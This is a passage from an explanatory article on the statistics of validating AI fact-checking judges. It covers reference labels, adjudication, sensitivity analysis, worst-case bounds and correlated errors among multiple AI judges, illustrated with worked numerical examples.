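There is less evidence on whether fact-checkers rate the same statement differently depending on the speaker's party. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois cite two studies in which fact-checkers generally agreed about the same claim and two that found disagreements. They also cite a finding that fact-checkers share the political leaning of their media outlets, but this leaning could come from which claims they choose to check as well as from how they rate them.

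Fact-checkers' choice of claims matters when researchers validate a judge on a published archive, but not when researchers draw claims at random from their own study and only ask fact-checkers to label them. *Fact-check?* cites a count in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those by Snopes, another fact-checking site, gave a verdict of true or mostly true. Such an archive contains few accurate claims for measuring the judge's sensitivity, which usually affects a comparison of chatbots most. Those few are also unusual, because somebody doubted them enough to have them checked.

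### Getting better reference labels

Using several raters per claim helps if they make different mistakes. If each rater accepted 90% of chatbot A's accurate claims and 85% of B's, and their mistakes were independent, the majority of three would accept 97.2% of A's accurate claims and 93.9% of B's. This would reduce the false gap from 4 points to 2.6. If all three make the same mistakes, for example because none of them can find an obscure council document, the majority is no better than one rater.

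A politically balanced panel can cancel partisan mistakes if each side's raters are too harsh on the other side's claims by as much as the other side's raters are too lenient on them. But balance doesn't correct mistakes that raters of both parties make. Researchers should also report each party's ratings separately, since an average can hide opposite errors, as it could have in the layperson check by Lin and colleagues.

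Experts who look up primary sources can still miss a lot of errors. *DeepFact* (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level expertise to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists were right on only 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims, 120 of which contained planted errors. They must therefore have missed at least 27% of the planted errors, and almost half if they judged the other 23 hidden claims correctly.

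The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and reasoning of three increasingly capable AI fact-checkers, and changed a label only if the AI had better evidence. In the first round, they accepted the AI's correction in 80% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI right, and kept their answer in 83% of the cases where they had been right and the AI wrong. After three rounds, 90.9% of the labels were right.

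Researchers can do this and still follow the advice to hide the judge's verdict from raters. Raters first label the claims without help, and an adjudicator then weighs the evidence for each verdict without knowing the condition or which verdict came from the AI. Researchers can use the blind labels to measure how often people and the judge disagree, and the adjudication to determine who was right.

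Adjudicators also have to check disagreements in both directions and some claims on which everyone agreed. In Wilde and colleagues' study, senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had called false and the specialists had called true. For 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. This is good evidence that many apparent false rejections were not clear errors. But a review of only these claims can't find claims that the judge wrongly accepted, so using it to revise the labels would make the judge look better than it is.

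Some claims will remain unsettled, and forcing raters to choose hides this. It is better to let them answer "unresolved" and calculate the result under different rules. In this invented example, raters find 80% of A's claims accurate, 14% inaccurate and 6% unresolved. For B, the figures are 74%, 16% and 10%:

| Treatment of unresolved claims | A | B | Gap in points (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inaccurate | 80% | 74% | +6 |
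| Left out | 85.1% | 82.2% | +2.9 |
| All accurate | 86% | 84% | +2 |
| A's inaccurate, B's accurate | 80% | 84% | −4 |
| A's accurate, B's inaccurate | 86% | 74% | +12 |

Chatbot A stays ahead of chatbot B under any rule that treats both chatbots' unresolved claims alike. Someone could still dispute the result if they suspect that most of B's unresolved claims are accurate and most of A's are inaccurate.

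Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, propose similar bounds and use disagreement between AI models to find the ambiguous texts. They had 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowdworkers label texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed more on texts that people also disagreed on, and clearer instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models. They therefore argue that researchers shouldn't automatically prefer the human label when a model disagrees with it. This seems right for ambiguous texts, but models can agree on a wrong answer, so researchers can't assume that every unanimous label is correct.

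### Correcting the human labels too

Adjudicating every human label is expensive. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the DSL method from the previous section to studies in which the judge labels every claim, ordinary raters label a random sample, and an expert adjudicates a random part of that sample.

The method applies the DSL correction twice. The first time, it predicts the expert's label from the raters' labels, the judge's score and other features, then corrects these predictions using the expert's labels. The second time, it runs ordinary DSL with the corrected labels in place of the human labels.

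Here is an example with 200 claims from chatbot B, using the raters' verdict as the prediction. The expert rechecks a quarter of the accepted claims and half of the rejected ones:

| Raters' verdict | Claims | Rechecked | Mistakes found | Estimated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 152 | 38 | 1 | 4 |
| Inaccurate | 48 | 24 | 6 | 12 |

The raters accepted 76% of the claims. Subtracting the 4 estimated false acceptances and adding the 12 false rejections gives 160 accurate claims, or 80%. With only 62 rechecked claims, the adjudication alone contributes a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

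The raters are allowed to be biased, and to make the same mistakes as each other or the judge. But researchers have to know each claim's chance of being rated and its chance of being adjudicated by an expert, and both chances must be above zero for every claim. The common practice of adjudicating only disagreements breaks this rule, because claims on which the raters agree have no chance of being adjudicated, so the expert never sees the raters' shared mistakes.

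The expert's labels also have to be right. For subjective labels, Chew and Williams define the truth as whatever the adjudication process would decide, so their method can't correct a bias in that process. In their simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, the confidence intervals had the intended coverage. When the raters' labels were informative, the typical error was 10–17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone. This gain is modest, so precision still depends largely on the number of adjudicated claims.

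### How much error would erase a gap

When human labels are too few or too disputed to correct for the judge's errors, researchers can calculate how unequal those errors would have to be between models to explain the result. This is called a sensitivity analysis (unrelated to the judge's sensitivity). For example, if the judge accepts 80% of model A's claims and 70% of model B's, researchers can calculate how much its error rates would have to differ between the two models to produce that 10-point gap if both were equally truthful.

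1. Assume that the chatbots are equally accurate, and choose a plausible level, such as 80%.
2. Write down the gap that the judge's errors would create. If FR is the false rejection rate, FA the false acceptance rate and θ the true accuracy, the false gap is θ × (FR of B − FR of A) + (1 − θ) × (FA of A − FA of B).
3. Find the difference in false rejections that would explain the whole gap by itself. Here it is 10 / 0.80, or 12.5 points.
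4. Repeat the calculation for combinations of both kinds of error.
5. Compare these differences with what human labels and earlier experiments suggest is plausible.

This grid shows how many of the 10 points would remain unexplained:

| Extra false rejections for B, in points | No extra false acceptances for A | 10 points more for A | 20 points more for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
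| 10 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 12.5 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 15 | −2 | −4 | −6 |

The model that is actually more accurate is A if the number is positive and B if it is negative. Dividing the number by the judge's J on A gives an estimate of the true gap when B is 80% accurate. If J is 0.75, for example, an unexplained gap of 6 points corresponds to a true gap of 8.

A 12.5-point difference in sensitivity is plausible if one chatbot hedges everything and the other never does. In the experiment with hedged answers described earlier, hedging lowered GPT-4o's sensitivity by 19 points on one chatbot's answers and 6.6 on another's. A 10-point gap between two such chatbots could therefore be false. A 12.5-point difference in sensitivity is much less likely if both chatbots write in a similar style and answer the same questions.

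A few human labels may not be enough to tell whether the judge's error rates differ between chatbots. Suppose people label 50 claims from each chatbot and find 40 accurate ones in each set, and the judge wrongly rejected two of the 40 both times. The observed difference in rejection rates is zero, but its 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points in either direction, almost enough to explain the whole gap between the chatbots' scores.

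The same grid also works for a gap that researchers have already corrected with human labels, but the errors in the grid are then the raters' instead of the judge's.

### Worst-case bounds

Researchers may be willing to assume only that the judge reaches some minimum sensitivity and specificity in every condition. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what this implies. If sensitivity is at least a, specificity is at least b, and the judge accepts a share p of the claims, true accuracy must lie in this range:

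(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a

Limits below 0% become 0%, and limits above 100% become 100%. The lower limit applies if the judge accepts every accurate claim and as many inaccurate ones as the minimum specificity allows. The upper limit applies if the judge rejects every inaccurate claim and accepts only as many accurate ones as the minimum sensitivity requires.

For a judge that accepts 80% of A's claims and 70% of B's, the bounds are:

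| Minimum sensitivity / specificity | True accuracy, A | True accuracy, B | True gap in points (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% / 80% | 75–94% | 63–82% | −7 to +32 |
| 90% / 90% | 78–89% | 67–78% | 0 to +22 |
| 95% / 95% | 79–84% | 68–74% | +5 to +16 |

If the minimum sensitivity and minimum specificity are the same, both must exceed 100% minus the measured gap to prove that A is ahead. A 10-point gap requires a judge with sensitivity and specificity above 90% on both chatbots, and a 3-point gap requires above 97%. Few judges will meet that standard, so worst-case bounds are mainly useful for large gaps.

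The minimums should also allow for sampling error. If a judge accepted 85% of 160 accurate claims in a validation sample, its sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 80%, so 80% is the safer minimum to enter.

### A sensitivity analysis in practice

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this kind of analysis to study whether people stop using a chatbot after it refuses a request. Models sometimes refuse one prompt but answer a nearly identical one, so Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case. An AI judge decided which responses were refusals, so any errors it made would mislabel the condition (refused or answered), whereas a fact-checking judge's errors mislabel the outcome.

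If the judge's mistakes were unrelated to what users did next, they would only make the effect look smaller. But the judge might label "I can't do X, but here is Y" as a refusal, and users might respond differently to such answers. Kireyev therefore calculated how many labels would have to be wrong to cancel the effect, assuming the mistakes favored the result as much as possible.

For GPT-4o on risky prompts, refusals lowered the share of users who continued by 2.9 points. The reported thresholds imply that about 7.1% continued after a refusal, compared with an estimated 10% without one. If some of the "refusals" were actually answers, and none of those users continued, the effect would disappear when the mislabeled share reached:

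1 − 7.1 / 10.0 = 29%

A second AI judge disagreed with 12.5% of the refusal labels, well below this threshold. But if some refusals were mislabeled as answers, and all the users who received them continued, errors in only 3.1% of the answer labels would be enough. The second judge disagreed with 2.4% of the answer labels, which is only slightly below that level.

Kireyev also checked the first formula by changing labels and repeating the full analysis. The effect disappeared at 24.5% rather than 29% for GPT-4o, and at 17.6% rather than 31.5% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo. When Kireyev used only the second judge's labels, six of the seven significant effects remained significant. The seventh, for the model Vicuna-13b, shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8.

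This is a good example for fact-checking studies to follow because it compares the error needed to overturn a result with an observed rate of disagreement. However, two AI judges can both be wrong about the same response, so their error rates can exceed the rate at which they disagree. A human-labeled sample would be a better comparison.

### Why agreement among judges isn't enough

Several AI judges that agree seem to offer a way to do without human labels. But each additional judge adds little if its errors are correlated with the others'. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much information as this number of independent votes:

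n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these cases, the judges chose the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of all items. If fact-checking judges share a similar tendency, they will reject the same accurate claims.

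*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when they were unanimous. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. The formula behind that figure also understates the possible error, because it covers only the random error that remains and not bias. If every judge rejects accurate claims that are hard to look up, a hundred judges will produce the same false gap between models as one judge.

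Latent-class models use the pattern of agreement among judges to estimate accuracy and the judges' error rates together. The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, can start with the majority verdict as a provisional label for each claim. It estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity from these labels, updates the labels by giving better judges more weight, and repeats both steps until the results settle. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains that this method assumes the judges' mistakes are unrelated once we know whether a claim is accurate. The three-judge formula described earlier makes the same assumption.

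Suppose three judges make the same mistakes as the judge in the example where chatbots A and B are both 80% accurate. All three accept the same 80% of A's claims and the same 70% of B's. Because they never disagree, the method estimates that all three are perfect and that A is ten points more accurate than B.

More flexible models allow for some dependence, for example by giving every claim a hidden level of difficulty that affects all judges, but researchers then have to assume the form of that dependence. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that if judges' errors can depend on each other in any way, their verdicts are compatible with every true accuracy from 0% to 100%, because the pattern of votes could be the same for accurate and inaccurate claims. Assuming that accurate claims get at least as many positive votes as inaccurate ones doesn't help, because the two patterns could still be the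 same.

Asking one judge repeatedly has the same problem. The latent-class model for repeated verdicts in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) assumes that the judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The smallest judge model in the paper's tests met this condition, with a J of about 0.09, even though it accepted 79% of incorrect answers. A majority vote over many runs of such a judge would still accept most incorrect answers. If a judge rejects an obscure but accurate claim every time, its verdicts on that claim look the same as its verdicts on a false one.

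### What changing the wording or the party can show

Researchers can measure how wording or political side shifts a judge's errors without knowing which claims are true. They write each claim in two versions that differ only in that respect and give both to the judge. Both sets have the same true accuracy, so any difference in acceptance rates comes from the judge's errors. If a judge accepts 84% of the plain versions and 76% of the loaded ones, the wording creates a false gap of 8 percentage points, whether 60% or 90% of the claims are accurate.

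People still have to check that the change doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Jakob and colleagues had to discard about three quarters of their German claims at this step. Changing the party is harder, because "Republicans voted for the bill" may be true when "Democrats voted for the bill" is false. Changing the speaker's name works better, as does using invented cases that are equally plausible for either party. Researchers can give the same pairs to human raters to see whether they also treat the two sides differently.

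Such a test measures only the effect of the feature that researchers change, so it won't show whether one chatbot brings up facts that are harder to find. But it can expose errors that a panel of judges would miss, such as the bias against judgmental words that all six models shared in the German study.

### Why a judge's verdicts can't reveal its own bias

Xu and colleagues showed that a judge's verdicts alone can't reveal whether the judge prefers elaborate answers or the answers really differ in quality, because both would produce the same verdicts. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help. On real data, every possible strength of the bias fit the verdicts equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

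A program can still compute a "corrected" ranking, but the size of the correction depends on the program's starting assumptions. The usual assumption is that elaboration and quality are unrelated. If elaborate answers are better, the correction removes some of their real advantage. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the correction started to do more harm than good once the correlation between elaboration and quality reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the setup. When the simulated judge had no bias, the correction reduced the share of the best answers that the method found from 86% to 79%.

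Researchers can isolate the effect of answer order by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. Any change in the verdict must then come from the order. They have also been able to estimate the bias from elaboration by comparing verdicts on terse and elaborate versions of the same content.

The other solution is to use a small set of trusted labels. Before applying the correction, Xu and colleagues used such labels to test whether it brought the judge closer to the truth. With at least ten labeled answers, no harmful correction passed the test in 6,000 decisions, although they estimate that the true rate could be as high as 6%. Ten labels can be enough to decide whether to use a correction, but measuring a gap of a few points between two chatbots takes hundreds.
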